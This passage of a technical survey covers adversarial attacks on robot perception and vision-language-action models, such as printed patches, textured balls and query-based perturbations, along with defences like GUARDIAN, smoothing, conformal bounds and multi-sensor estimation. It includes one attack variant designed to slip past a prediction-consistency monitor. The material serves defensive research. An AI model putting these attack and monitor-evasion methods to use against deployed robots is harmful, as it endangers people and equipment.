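Both kinds of patch can hide something the robot needs to see, so most of the difference between the last two columns must come from the pattern. Noise alone accounts for 21 of the 75 percentage points that the attack added for OpenVLA, and about 5 of the 31 for π0.

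The attacker needed the parameters of the model's image and instruction encoders, but not those of the large network that turns their outputs into actions. The attack added the patches to the images digitally, using a separate patch for each camera on the two models that have two cameras. A single physical sticker would look different to each camera, so these results may overstate what one sticker could do.

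The adversarial patches looked somewhat like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models rely too heavily on the arm's appearance, because it is in nearly every training image. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports results consistent with this. OpenVLA failed every run with a patch on the simulated robot's arm, and 75.4% of runs with a patch made to look like an object in the scene. Each task had only five trials, so the exact figures are uncertain. The paper also tested six kinds of noise added to the whole image, and OpenVLA failed between 48% and 85% of the time. Strong noise can therefore do as much harm as some attacks, so a failure rate under attack is hard to interpret without a noise test of similar strength.

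### A printed patch and a textured ball

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a printed patch on a real arm controlled by OpenVLA. The patch was 18 centimetres square and stood in the workspace, facing an overhead camera. It cut the success rate from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. Each task had 50 trials with the patch and 50 without, so drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

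The attacker sees only the first part of a run before fixing the patch's design, but needs information from inside the model, such as which parts of the image the model weights most. In simulation, patches designed from the first 30 frames made 81% of runs fail on average. Two defences that take little computation barely helped: compressing the images lowered the failure rate to 79%, and blurring them lowered it to 80%.

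The physical test did not include a blank or random patch for comparison. An unfamiliar board in the workspace might confuse the robot whatever is printed on it. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA dropped about 21 points with a noise patch. It dropped 60 and 50 points with the real patch, so the board alone probably explains some of the drop but not most of it.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker places a ball with a printed texture in the scene. The ball is slightly smaller than a tennis ball, with a radius of 3 centimetres. The researchers designed the texture in a simulator, which took about a week on one graphics processor. They used only the models' outputs, so the attacker needs to run a model many times but doesn't need access to its internal numbers.

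On 13 simulated tasks, the ball lowered the average success rate of two models by 31 to 40 percentage points. In harder versions of the tasks, with clutter and changing light, the success rate fell from about a third to about 2%. On a real two-armed robot, the average success rate over five tasks fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for one model and from 60.2% to 28.4% for the other. The paper doesn't give the number of trials on the real robot.

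The study also had no plain ball for comparison. A plain ball might have lowered success too, since clutter and changing light alone had cut one model's success from 57% to 34% and the other's from 75% to 35%. A ball with a texture designed only to make the robot's movements jerky lowered success by just 8 to 12 points, so the presence of a ball, whatever its texture, probably accounts for no more than that.

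### Small action errors that add up

A *world-action model* both chooses actions and predicts how the scene will change. *BadWAM* attacked three such models in simulation. The robot carries out a short sequence of actions, takes new images and plans again, and the attacker computes a new perturbation each time the robot plans. At every planning step, *BadWAM* compared the actions the model chose with and without the perturbation to get the action error defined above.

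The action errors continued throughout each run and added up to substantially more in failed runs than in successful ones. In one example, no single action was obviously disastrous. The robot first reached for the right objects, then gradually drifted off course, knocked things over and failed to grasp the second object it needed.

This pattern suggests that small errors accumulate until the robot fails, but part of the effect may come from drift making later errors larger. A robot that is off course sees scenes unlike its training data, where the same perturbation may change its actions more.

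How much small errors matter also depends on whether the machine can undo them. A constant steering error of 1 degree moves the taxiing aircraft only about 1.4 metres off the centreline, because the policy keeps correcting. A robot arm, however, may be unable to recover an object it has knocked over. When errors can't be undone, a limit on the action error at each step is not enough without an analysis of the whole run.

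Random noise alone caused much of the drop in task success in these experiments. One model completed 98.1% of its LIBERO tasks on clean images, 71.0% with random noise and 61.5% under attack. The noise and the attack each changed pixel values by at most about 8/255 of the brightness range. The attacker saw only the model's outputs and could try just 16 altered images per planning step, which is very few for an image with about 300,000 values. An attacker with access to the model's internal calculations lowered success to 49.2%, using only one perturbation for the whole run. On a second set of tasks, the 16-query attack was much weaker, lowering the same model's success from 93.3% to 86.0%.

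Checking whether the predicted scene looks right may not reliably catch an attack. A version of the attack that also tried to keep the prediction unchanged lowered success on LIBERO to 63.0%, almost as far as the ordinary attack did. The predictions still shifted, but less than under the ordinary attack. None of these attacks were tested on a real robot, because collisions and movements outside the safe workspace couldn't be ruled out.

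### Training on attacked images

*Adversarial fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on attacked inputs. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the part of OpenVLA that processes images to produce the same internal representation of a scene with and without a patch, while keeping its representation of clean scenes close to the original. They regularly restarted the patch design during training so that the network didn't learn to resist only one pattern.

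Fine-tuning lowered the failure rate under attack from 100% to about 66%. With a random-noise patch, the rate fell from 47% to 27%, close to the rate on clean images. Fine-tuning removed nearly all the harm from noise but less than half the harm from the attack. On clean images, the failure rate rose by about 1.5 points on average, but it rose by 5.3 points on one group of tasks and fell by 4.1 on another.

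Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested the same kind of fine-tuning on OpenVLA-OFT, with patches on both cameras. On the longest tasks, it raised success under attack from 10.0% to 85.2% and lowered success on clean images by less than one percentage point. But those patches had been designed against the original model. With patches redesigned against the fine-tuned model, success on the longest tasks was only 43.8%. On another group of tasks, redesigning the patches lowered success from 96.2% to 85.4%. The results with redesigned patches better indicate how the fine-tuned model would perform against an attacker who can study it.

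Fine-tuning against one attack may also do little against another. A fine-tuned OpenVLA succeeded in 60.4% of runs under the attack used in its training but in 2.8% under a different one. With a different training method, the success rates were 74.6% and 73.0%, so a model can resist both attacks, though a third could still work.

*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) gives a less favourable summary. It reports that adversarial fine-tuning typically restores 10–50% of the lost robustness and lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 5–15%. It also derives a theoretical limit beyond which, for a given task and attacker, a model can gain robustness only by losing capability. The small performance losses in the two patch studies don't contradict this, since a model may be well short of the limit.

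Other defences leave the model unchanged and check its inputs. For example, *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) compares the position of the robot's arm in the camera images with the position measured by its joint sensors.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also found that the parameter changes from fine-tuning one model can protect another model trained for different tasks, if both started from the same network. They rescaled these changes and added them to the second model. On a real robot arm attacked with printed patches, this raised the average success rate from 20.3% to 45.8%.

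## Error bounds computed during operation with the attacker included

Training a network on attacked images makes harmful errors rarer, but it doesn't give an error bound that a safety proof could use. GUARDIAN, the safety filter that Rober and colleagues built for the taxiing aircraft, calculates a new bound for every image during operation. That bound accounts for every change an attacker with budget ε could have made to the image.

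### How GUARDIAN chooses an input

Most of the computation happens before deployment. Software solves the Hamilton-Jacobi game between the disturbances and a controller that knows the true state, then stores the value V(x) for a grid of states. Here, V(x) is the smallest future distance to the runway's edge. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form Ω, the largest set in which the controller can guarantee safety.

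Ω is smaller than the runway. An aircraft 9 metres from the centreline with its nose pointing 20 degrees outward is still on the runway but outside Ω. Even at the steering limit of 12 degrees, it moves another 1.4 metres outward before its nose is parallel to the centreline.

While the aircraft is moving, the software repeats four steps:

1. It receives an image ỹ ("y-tilde"), which an attacker may have altered. No grey value can differ from the true one by more than ε, so the true image y is somewhere in the set of images with |y_i − ỹ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i.
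2. CROWN, the verification method that encloses each neuron between two lines, calculates a lower limit a and an upper limit b on each of the network's outputs over that whole set. The estimate that the network would have made from the true image lies between a and b.
3. Even that estimate can be wrong by up to the nominal error bound e, so the software widens the range on both sides. The true state lies in the set X = [a − e, b + e].
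4. The filter tests the controller's proposed input u on all of X by calculating

W(X, u) = the smallest V(next state) over every state in X and every disturbance

If W is zero or more, the proposed input goes through. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the input that maximizes W.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that CROWN bounds the position estimate for the true image between 7.5 and 9.1 metres and the heading estimate between −1 and 3 degrees, where positive headings point outward. The nominal error bounds are 0.5 metres and 1 degree, so X runs from 7 to 9.6 metres and from −2 to 4 degrees. The worst state in X is 9.6 metres out, heading 4 degrees outward. If the controller's command is to go straight ahead, the filter allows it, because even from that state a hard turn a tenth of a second later would keep the aircraft on the runway. The filter intervenes only when waiting another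 step could make it too late to keep the aircraft on the runway.

For the taxiing aircraft, each X is computed from the current received image alone, and the budget limits how far that image can be from the true one, rather than from a prediction as in the boat example. For the same received image, X is therefore no larger after a long attack than after a short one.

### The theorem and its assumptions

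The first three steps ensure that X contains the true state. Under two assumptions, the theorem further shows that the machine stays in Ω even when no input is safe for every state in X.

The first is that states near the edge of Ω need the same correction as their neighbours. In symbols, there is a region N around the edge in which V is smooth, and every convex set of states S inside N has a direction of input K such that

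∇V(f(s, u, d)) · g(s) u ≥ 0

for every state s in S, every disturbance d and every allowed input u in K. Here f(s, u, d) is the next state, ∇V is the slope of V, and g(s) is the effect of the input. With a single input such as steering, K can only be left, right or, where steering makes no difference, both. Near the runway's left edge, for example, steering further to the right must never lower V.

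The second assumption limits the size of X. Let Ω₁ be the set of states from which the machine is certain to be in Ω after one more step, whatever the input and the disturbance. Whenever the filter intervenes, every state in X must lie in N or Ω₁, and the states outside Ω₁ must fit into a single convex subset of N. All the states in X that are in danger then need the same correction. If X reaches both edges of the runway, the assumption fails.

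The theorem states that if the machine starts in Ω and both assumptions hold, then the true state is in Ω at every step. The proof has two cases:

- If the input gives W ≥ 0, it is safe for every state in X, and the true state is one of them.
- If no input gives W ≥ 0, suppose the needed correction is to the right. The filter then steers as far right as it can. The true state is in Ω, so some steering angle would keep it there. The filter's angle is at least as far to the right, and steering further right never lowers V, so the true state stays in Ω.

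In the second case, the aircraft can be safe while part of X lies outside the safe set. X can grow suddenly when the aircraft reaches a place where the network is more sensitive to altered pixels. If X now runs from 8.5 to 10.3 metres, no steering command is safe for all of it, because an aircraft at 10.3 metres has already left the runway. But the real aircraft was in Ω at the last step and the filter's input kept it there, so it can't be at 10.3 metres. The hard turn that would be best at 10.3 metres is also safe for the real aircraft.

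Engineers can check the first assumption before deployment. The software has to check the second during operation, because the size of X depends on the image. If that check fails, the filter still produces an input, but the theorem no longer covers it. Some tasks also fit the first assumption badly. A car approaching a post in the middle of the road should steer left if it is slightly left of the post and right if it is slightly right of it. If X contains both positions, no single steering direction is safe for both.

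### The taxiing test

Rober and colleagues used a projected gradient descent attack that changed each grey value by at most 0.021. It drove the unfiltered aircraft off the runway, but with GUARDIAN, the aircraft started from the same state and stayed on the runway. Each step took 0.032 seconds to compute on a desktop computer, about a third of the 0.1 seconds between pictures.

To check the theorem, they also simulated 100,000 trajectories that the real aircraft could have followed, given the images the software received. Each began at a random state in the first X and included random disturbances. If a state fell outside the current X, the program moved it back in, because the received image had ruled it out. All 100,000 trajectories stayed on the runway, although X extended past the runway's edge between 233 and 236 metres along the runway, where the filter commanded the hardest possible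 right turn.

All 100,000 trajectories share the images and steering commands of a single attacked run, so they don't represent 100,000 different attacks. They are good evidence that the filter protected the aircraft during that run, whatever its true position was. The argument for safety under other attacks relies on the theorem.

In the experiment with the circling vehicle and its landmarks, GUARDIAN kept every run inside the square. An ordinary reachability filter, which treats the estimate as the true state, let at least one run leave it.

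### A comparison with three barrier filters

Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with three filters based on control barrier functions, using the machine on a line. The machine's safe positions run from −1 to 1, and its sensor is far more sensitive to attack near −1. The controller first tried to move the machine to −0.95 and later to 0.95. The attacker shifted every reading by the full budget, in the direction that put the true position at the lower end of X.

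| Filter | Budget ε = 0.1 | Budget ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | Safe, and reached the upper target | Safe, with more caution where X was larger |
| Measurement-robust | Safe, but more cautious than GUARDIAN | Failed to find a permitted input |
| Robust | Safe, but equally cautious at both ends | Guarantee covers only an enlarged safe set |
| Adaptive robust | Left the safe set at the lower end | Guarantee covers only an enlarged safe set |

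The measurement-robust filter used the same sets X as GUARDIAN, so the difference between them comes from how they choose the input. The robust filter used one maximum error for all positions, which made it too cautious near the upper end.

GUARDIAN's protection reduces the machine's range, and the sensor formula can be used to calculate by how much. With a budget of 0.1, the lower end of X reaches −1 when the estimate is about −0.61, so the filter stops the machine there instead of at −0.95. With a budget of 0.2, it stops the machine at an estimate of about −0.24. At the upper end, X extends only to 0.977 even with the larger budget, so the machine can still go to 0.95.

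For this machine, the guarantee holds as long as X doesn't extend beyond both −0.99 and 0.99 at once. By the sensor formula, this condition holds for any budget up to about 0.75, although with a budget that large the filter would leave the machine almost no room to move.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the barrier filters weren't designed to resist attacks, as Rober and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only one very simple machine. But it shows that a good error bound is not enough if the filter can't find an input when the bound is large.

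### What the guarantee takes for granted

Under the sensor formula, the true position can lie beyond the filter's calculated worst case if the attacker exceeds the assumed budget. If engineers set ε to 0.1 and the attacker changes each reading by 0.2, the filter still stops the machine at an estimate of −0.61, where it calculates a worst case of −1. The true position is about −1.39.

The error bound e has to hold wherever an attack can take the aircraft, so ordinary runs near the centreline are not enough to calibrate it. GUARDIAN keeps the aircraft in Ω, so engineers know which region the calibration must cover. They would have to place the aircraft near the edges of that region and at unusual angles, and repeat this for every lighting condition it will operate in. If e is only an observed or probabilistic limit, the safety guarantee is no stronger than that limit.

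The theorem covers only machines with one control input. The filter can set that input to the end of its allowed range, which is guaranteed to be far enough for the true state. With two inputs, such as steering and braking, the combination that is best for the worst state in X may not be safe for the true state. Rober and colleagues think the method may still work in practice with several inputs. The circling vehicle had two inputs, but its motion in one direction didn't affect its motion in the other, so they built a separate filter for each.

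Computing V on a grid limits the method to machines with few state variables. The suggested replacement for the grid is a neural network that learns V, but the guarantee would then also depend on that network's accuracy. CROWN's running time grows more slowly, as a polynomial in the number of layers and neurons, but its limits are looser for large networks, which makes X larger and the second assumption more likely to fail.

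### Certified predictions for a controller that can handle a range

*Randomised smoothing* adds different random noise to many copies of an image and runs the network on each copy, without analysing the network's internals. It then uses the median answer, or the most common answer if the network chooses from a list. A small change to the image hardly affects this result, because the noisy copies of the original and altered images largely overlap.

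*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses this to protect a car whose network estimates the road's grip from images. The network outputs the *cornering stiffness*, which determines how much sideways force the tyres produce for a given slip angle, and the controller uses it to choose a safe speed. In the paper's experiments, cornering stiffness ranges from 20,000 to 40,000 newtons per radian on snow and from 80,000 to 120,000 on a sunny day. An attacker who makes snow look like a sunny road could therefore make the car drive much too fast.

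If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's change has an overall size of at most ε (the square root of the summed squares), the median for the altered image lies between two percentiles of the answers for the original:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ) and upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When ε equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles, and when ε is twice σ, they are the 2nd and 98th. The controller receives a range of stiffness values and guarantees stability for every value in it. A larger ε widens the range and lowers the permitted speed, in the extreme to zero. A car can usually accept that, but an aircraft in flight can't.

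The theorem as printed calculates the range from the original image, which the controller doesn't have during an attack. The same reasoning applies to the received image if the range is extended past both percentiles by the network's ordinary error, as in GUARDIAN's third step.

When the network chooses from a list of conditions, some mistakes are harmless. Mistaking a sunny road for snow only slows the car down. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each condition a set of safe answers and calculated how large a change must be to produce an answer outside that set:

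(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(P_a) − Φ⁻¹(P_b))

where P_a is the share of noisy copies that give the most common answer and P_b is the share that give the most common unsafe answer. With σ = 0.5, P_a = 0.9 and P_b = 0.05, the certified size is 0.73.

The tests used images from a driving simulator and two collections of real road images. When the network estimated stiffness as a number, an attack raised the measure of instability from 0 to 200 in all three sets. With smoothing, it stayed at 0, and the car's speed was at most about 1% below its normal value. Smoothing helped less when the network chose from a list. It reduced the instability under attack from 200 to 6.4 on the simulator images, and from 37.5 to 19 on one set of real images. The remaining instability suggests some attacks were larger than the certified size.

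The proof guarantees that the car stays within some distance of its ideal behaviour, but not that it stays in its lane. It also assumes that the controller knows the car's true position and heading, so it covers attacks on the estimate of grip but not on the estimate of position. The limit on the overall size of the attacker's change is restrictive for large images. In a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, a limit of 2 lets the attacker change every value by only about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The certificate is also statistical, because the software estimates the percentiles from a finite number of noisy copies.

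### A margin that grows when images look unfamiliar

ATOM-CBF, the filter of Yun and Azizan that becomes more cautious when observations look unfamiliar, has no attack budget. It calculates

margin = base error ratio × unfamiliarity score

The *base error ratio* is the largest ratio of true error to score in a set of calibration data. For the simulated racing car, it was 0.037 metres per unit of score. The average score on familiar obstacles was 4.3, so the distance part of the margin was typically about 16 centimetres. On the unfamiliar obstacles, the average score was about 2.5 times as high, which raised the distance part to roughly 40 centimetres.

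That version used a scoring method called SCOD, which compares a new input with the training data by how sensitive the network's output is to its internal parameters. The other version trained five networks and used their disagreement as the score. Its margin was similar on familiar obstacles, but the disagreement often rose tenfold or more on unfamiliar ones, which is why that car so often got stuck.

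Even with SCOD, the result depended on which calibration data the researchers discarded. A few points combined a very low score with a noticeable error, and these made the ratio much larger. The car reached its goal in 96.1% of runs when about 15% of the data was removed. When almost none was removed, the ratio for distance more than doubled and the car reached its goal in only 28.3% of runs. The car never collided, so the choice affected only how useful the filter was.

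Yun and Azizan call their results empirical safety assurances that depend on the score reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs. They decided against using a conformal quantile for the ratio because its guarantee would not hold for unfamiliar inputs. Their experiments included no attacker.

An attacker with access to the networks could probably keep the score low while causing a large error, much as one *BadWAM* attack, designed to keep the robot's predictions unchanged, disrupted the robot. Five networks make this harder, because the attacker must cause the same error in all of them.

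An attacker who can replace the whole image with a genuine picture from the centreline doesn't need a search, because that picture gets a low score wherever the aircraft is. GUARDIAN also fails against this attacker, because the change exceeds its budget. ATOM-CBF can respond to unplanned scenes such as fog, while GUARDIAN covers every change within ε, including changes that look ordinary.

### Adding the attack to a conformal bound

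*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) restores the conformal guarantee under attack by adding a term to the threshold. Suppose an attacker within the budget can raise any score by at most M. If the score without an attack is within the conformal threshold q, the score under attack is within q + M, so the new bound holds with the same probability as the old one. If the attacker can shift the estimate by at most 0.6 metres, the 0.8-metre bound from the earlier example becomes 1.4 metres.

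M is difficult to find. Gendler and colleagues averaged the score over noisy copies of the input, which limits how fast the score can change and gives M = ε/σ. Later work found that their formal guarantee was invalid, because an average over a finite number of copies is only an estimate. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) corrected for the estimation error, but the corrected method often returned sets containing every possible answer, so the paper also introduced two techniques to shrink them. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduced the computation by using a single noisy copy. Its experiments also confirmed that ordinary conformal sets contain the right answer too rarely when the calibration images are clean and the test images are attacked.

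Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, replaced the noisy copies with neural network verification. This made the method work for networks that output a number, and for attackers with a limit on each pixel. One version calibrates in the usual way and runs the verifier on each new input. If the score is simply the size of the position error, and the verifier limits the network's output to between a and b, the resulting set of positions is

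[a − q, b + q]

This is GUARDIAN's set with the conformal threshold q in place of the nominal error bound e. An engineer could therefore combine the two methods to get a probability for the final result.

The other version runs the verifier during calibration to find the worst score an attacker could cause on each calibration image. The machine then needs no verifier while running, so this version suits networks too large to verify in a tenth of a second. But when the score is the position error, the result is again one fixed number, chosen to cover the worst places. In tests on image classification and simulated control tasks, both versions reached at least the intended probability.

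Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) write in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* that bounds for the worst attack tend to be overly cautious. Their alternative allows a small change to every input and an unlimited change to a fraction ρ of them. With 99 calibration runs, a 95% target and ρ = 3%, the bound is the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th, plus a term for the small changes. This works if severe attacks are rare, but the 95% is an average over all runs, so the bound could fail in every severely attacked run without violating the guarantee.

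All these proofs are about predictions, and M covers only the change in the image at a given state. If an attack steers a moving machine into states where the network is less accurate, the error can exceed q + M even if the attacker stays within the budget.

Two papers study a closely related shift, in which changing the controller changes the data. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), pedestrians react differently when a car changes its plan, and M covers the largest resulting change in their paths. The same group's *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the idea to barrier filters that allow for errors in the dynamics model.

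The later paper gives an extreme example in which a machine's model had the wrong sign, so it predicted that an input would move the machine away from the edge of the safe set when the input moved it towards the edge. Every calibration run was safe because the inputs were small and happened to push in a safe direction. A barrier filter with a margin calculated from those runs then drove the machine out of the safe set every time.

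In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the margin was meant to cover the model error in 90% of runs. A margin calibrated once did so in 66.8% of runs. Recalibrating it after every change of controller raised coverage to 87.2% without M and 99.8% with M. All three methods avoided every obstacle, so the maze is a better test of the error bound than of safety.

In principle, the same approach could cover the effect of a sensor attack on the machine's path. M would then have to include how far the attack can move the machine and how much the network's accuracy changes along the way. In the 2026 paper, the limit on such effects grows exponentially with the length of the run, so the bound could easily become too large to use for long runs.

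## Using several sensors when only some are attacked

The taxiing aircraft has a single camera, so it is protected only against changes within GUARDIAN's attack budget. A machine with several sensors can tolerate changes of any size if the attacker can reach only a few of those sensors. *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018) defines an estimator as resilient if its worst-case error stays finite under bounded disturbances and any attack on a limited number of sensors.

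### Three position sensors, then two

Suppose three sensors measure a robot's position along a line, each with noise of at most 0.5 metres, and an attacker controls one of them. The software uses the median, or middle reading. If the robot is at 4 metres and the other two sensors report 3.8 and 4.3, a false reading of 1,000 makes the median 4.3, whereas the average would be about 336. A false reading of −1,000 makes the median 3.8, and one between 3.8 and 4.3 becomes the median itself. The median always stays within the range of the other two readings, and since both are within 0.5 metres of the true position, the median is too.

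The error bound under attack is therefore 0.5 metres, the same as the nominal bound for one unattacked sensor. The median uses only the current readings, so the bound holds even if the attacker switches to a different sensor at every step.

If one of only two sensors is attacked, the software can't take a majority. If the sensors read 4 and 9 metres, the robot is either between 3.5 and 4.5 metres or between 8.5 and 9.5. Waiting may not help, because if the attacker always adds 5 metres to one reading, both intervals move with the robot.

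The input must be safe at every position in both intervals. If there is a wall at 10 metres, the robot must approach it as slowly as if it were at 9.5 metres, even if it is really at 4. But the filter can ignore the space between the intervals. If a pillar stands between 6 and 7 metres, a filter that used one interval from 3.5 to 9.5 would have to allow for positions inside the pillar, where no input is safe. With two intervals, standing still is safe. However, a machine that drifts may need opposite corrections at the two positions, and then no input is safe at both.

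### Why the honest sensors have to outnumber the attacked ones

Sensors often measure different quantities, so counting them isn't enough. A system is *observable* if its readings over some period, together with its known control inputs, determine its state when there is no noise. A position sensor makes a vehicle's speed observable because the software can work it out from successive positions, but a speed sensor alone doesn't make the position observable because the starting point is unknown.

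If an attacker controls up to s sensors of a linear system, software can always recover the state if and only if the system remains observable after any 2s sensors are removed (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013, *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*). The attacked sensors can report anything, but the condition assumes that the attacker can't switch to other sensors during the period and that the other sensors' readings contain no noise.

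To see why removing s sensors is not enough, suppose that without some group of 2s sensors the system is not observable. Then two different states, A and B, produce the same readings on all the sensors outside the group. The machine is in state A, and the attacker controls half of the group. The attacker makes that half report what it would report in state B, while the other half truthfully reports A. The readings now have two explanations:

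- The machine is in state A and the first half is under attack.
- The machine is in state B and the second half is under attack.

Both involve s attacked sensors, so the readings can't settle which is right.

The converse also holds. If two different states are consistent with the same readings, each with at most s sensors attacked, then at most 2s sensors are attacked in one case or the other. The remaining sensors are unattacked in both cases, so their readings fit both states, and the system is not observable from them alone.

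If every sensor measures the whole state, the condition requires at least one sensor to remain after 2s are removed, so there must be at least 2s + 1 sensors. For example, tolerating an attack on one position sensor takes at least three of them. No arrangement of sensors meets the condition once the attacker controls half of them.

Collecting more data doesn't remove the need for a limit on the number of attacked sensors. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) explains that each new reading adds one equation but may also add one unknown, the attacker's change to it. The same 2s condition holds for some nonlinear systems. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves it for *differentially flat* systems, whose state and inputs can be calculated from certain outputs and their rates of change.

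### A filter for every plausible state

Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, study how to keep a machine safe when the 2s condition fails. Their software takes every group of sensors that could be the unattacked ones and lists the *plausible* states, which are those consistent with all the readings from at least one group. The true state is always on the list, because the sensors that are actually unattacked form one of the groups. The list is finite if the system remains observable after the removal of any s sensors. From the inputs that satisfy the barrier condition for every plausible state, the safety filter then chooses the one closest to the controller's proposed input.

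The example is a simulated vehicle that can move in any direction on a flat surface. It has eight sensors, two each for its position and speed along two axes, here called east and north. If an attacker falsifies one speed sensor, the position sensors show which speed is right, but if the attacker falsifies one of the two east position sensors, the speed sensors can't show which position is right. The speed stays unambiguous whichever single sensor is attacked, so engineers can guarantee limits on it before deployment, provided the vehicle is within those limits once the software has collected its first few readings.

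In a harder test, the attacker controlled three sensors, one each for east position, east speed and north position. Both positions and both speeds had to stay between −4 and 4. All four were really 1 at the start, but the false readings gave 2 for the three attacked quantities. The software found four plausible states:

| | East position | East speed | North position | North speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
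| True state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False state | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| False state | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| False state | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

An east position of 1 with a speed of 2 is missing because successive positions would not match that speed. The filter kept both the true vehicle and the attacker's invented one within the limits, and changed the controller's input only when necessary.

The search is a serious obstacle for larger machines. With eight sensors, three of them attacked, there are 56 groups to check, but with 20 sensors, six of them attacked, there are 38,760. The safety guarantee also assumes that a single input suits every plausible state, and the two-sensor example shows that this assumption can fail.

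Knowing the whole state is often unnecessary, as the guarantee about speed shows. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows this for mobile phone networks, where a monitor hands control from a learned controller to a simpler one when the network approaches overload. In a six-cell model, the network tolerated one attacked channel if the monitor had to know the load in every cell, two if only one cell's load mattered for safety, and three if only the total load did.

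Another approach is to identify which sensors are under attack. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) keeps a probability for each possible set of attacked sensors and chooses control inputs that make these possibilities easier to distinguish. This relies on nonlinear dynamics, because in a linear system an input moves every plausible state by the same amount and so can't help identify the true one.

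### Tests on a drone

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to noisy sensors and tests it on a quadcopter. With bounded noise, each plausible state becomes a small region. For each group of sensors, the software finds the state that best fits the readings. It discards the group if the mismatch is larger than noise could cause, and otherwise adds a margin to the barrier condition for that state. The paper models only how the quadcopter's horizontal speed follows speed commands, to avoid using its full nonlinear dynamics.

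The drone flew around a quadrilateral course inside a square safe area. The software received two copies of its position and speed along each axis, and the attack changed one copy of one position coordinate. At first an ordinary barrier filter was in charge, then the attack began, and finally the secure filter took over. In the real flights, the safe area ran from −3 to 3 along each axis:

| Attack on the position reading | With the ordinary filter | With the secure filter |
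|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 | Left the safe area | Returned and stayed inside |
| Multiplied by 0.25 | Left the safe area | Returned and stayed inside |
| Shifted by 1.5 | Left the safe area | Returned and stayed inside, but kept away from one edge |
| Random noise added | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |

The method leads to caution in the third case because the drone could be at its true position or 1.5 further along, and both positions had to be inside the area. The true position therefore couldn't go beyond about 1.5 at that edge.

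The drone carried two flight controllers with separate sensors, but in these flights the second set of readings was a software copy of the first, and the attack changed one copy in software. The flights show that the filter works on a real drone with real delays, but they didn't test it with sensors that disagree a little even without an attack, or with an attack on the sensors themselves. The theorem again assumes that a suitable input always exists. When the filter found none, it commanded the drone to stop and hover, which a fixed-wing aircraft can't do.

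### A learned barrier function and a list of possible attacks

All these filters need a barrier function, which can be hard to find for a complicated machine. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems*, train a neural network to serve as one. They assume that engineers know the possible attack patterns, each a set of sensors that an attacker might control, but don't know which pattern is in use.

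The software runs one extended Kalman filter per pattern, and each filter leaves out the sensors in its pattern. The control input must satisfy the barrier condition for every estimate. If no input does, the software finds two estimates that are far apart and compares each with a third estimate, from a filter that leaves out the sensors in both patterns. It drops whichever estimate is too far from the third. If no input works even then, it drops the estimates that fit the readings used by their filters worst. The comparison works only if the sensors outside any two patterns are enough to track the state, which is much like the 2s condition.

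For any pattern on the list, the robot is guaranteed to stay in the safe set at all times with at least a chosen probability, such as 99%. This guarantee requires that, with the same probability, the estimate that ignores the attacked sensors stays close to the true state and to the estimates that ignore more sensors. It also requires the learned function to have zero training loss on samples that are spaced ever more closely.

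In one simulation, a mobile robot avoided a pedestrian while an attacker falsified a satellite-navigation reading. In the other, a satellite kept a safe distance from its target. A learned barrier function that didn't allow for attacks failed in both. The satellite's training data was far sparser than the sampling in the proof. It had only 4,096 samples, spaced about 1 unit apart, although the forbidden zone around the target had a radius of 0.25.

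Both simulations also used only two patterns, with one suspect reading each. The other readings were enough to determine the state, so an engineer could have ignored both suspect readings. The method would be more useful if any one of three sensors might be attacked, since ignoring all three would leave no readings.

### Comparing a robot's camera with its joints

An end-to-end policy has no state estimate to compare with a second sensor, but software can extract a partial estimate from inside the network. Wang and colleagues did this in November 2026 to protect vision-language-action models against adversarial patches. They noticed that patches that work across many tasks disturb the model's perception of the robot itself. Some create features resembling a second robot arm, and others suppress those of the real arm.

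The defence first calculates where the hand and wrist should appear in the image, using the joint sensors, the robot's known shape and the camera's calibrated position. It then measures how closely the network's features in each part of the image resemble those of a robot rather than the background. If the robot-like parts are too far from where the robot should be, the defence raises an alarm and hides the parts of the image that contribute most to the mismatch, one after another, until the mismatch is small enough or it reaches a limit.

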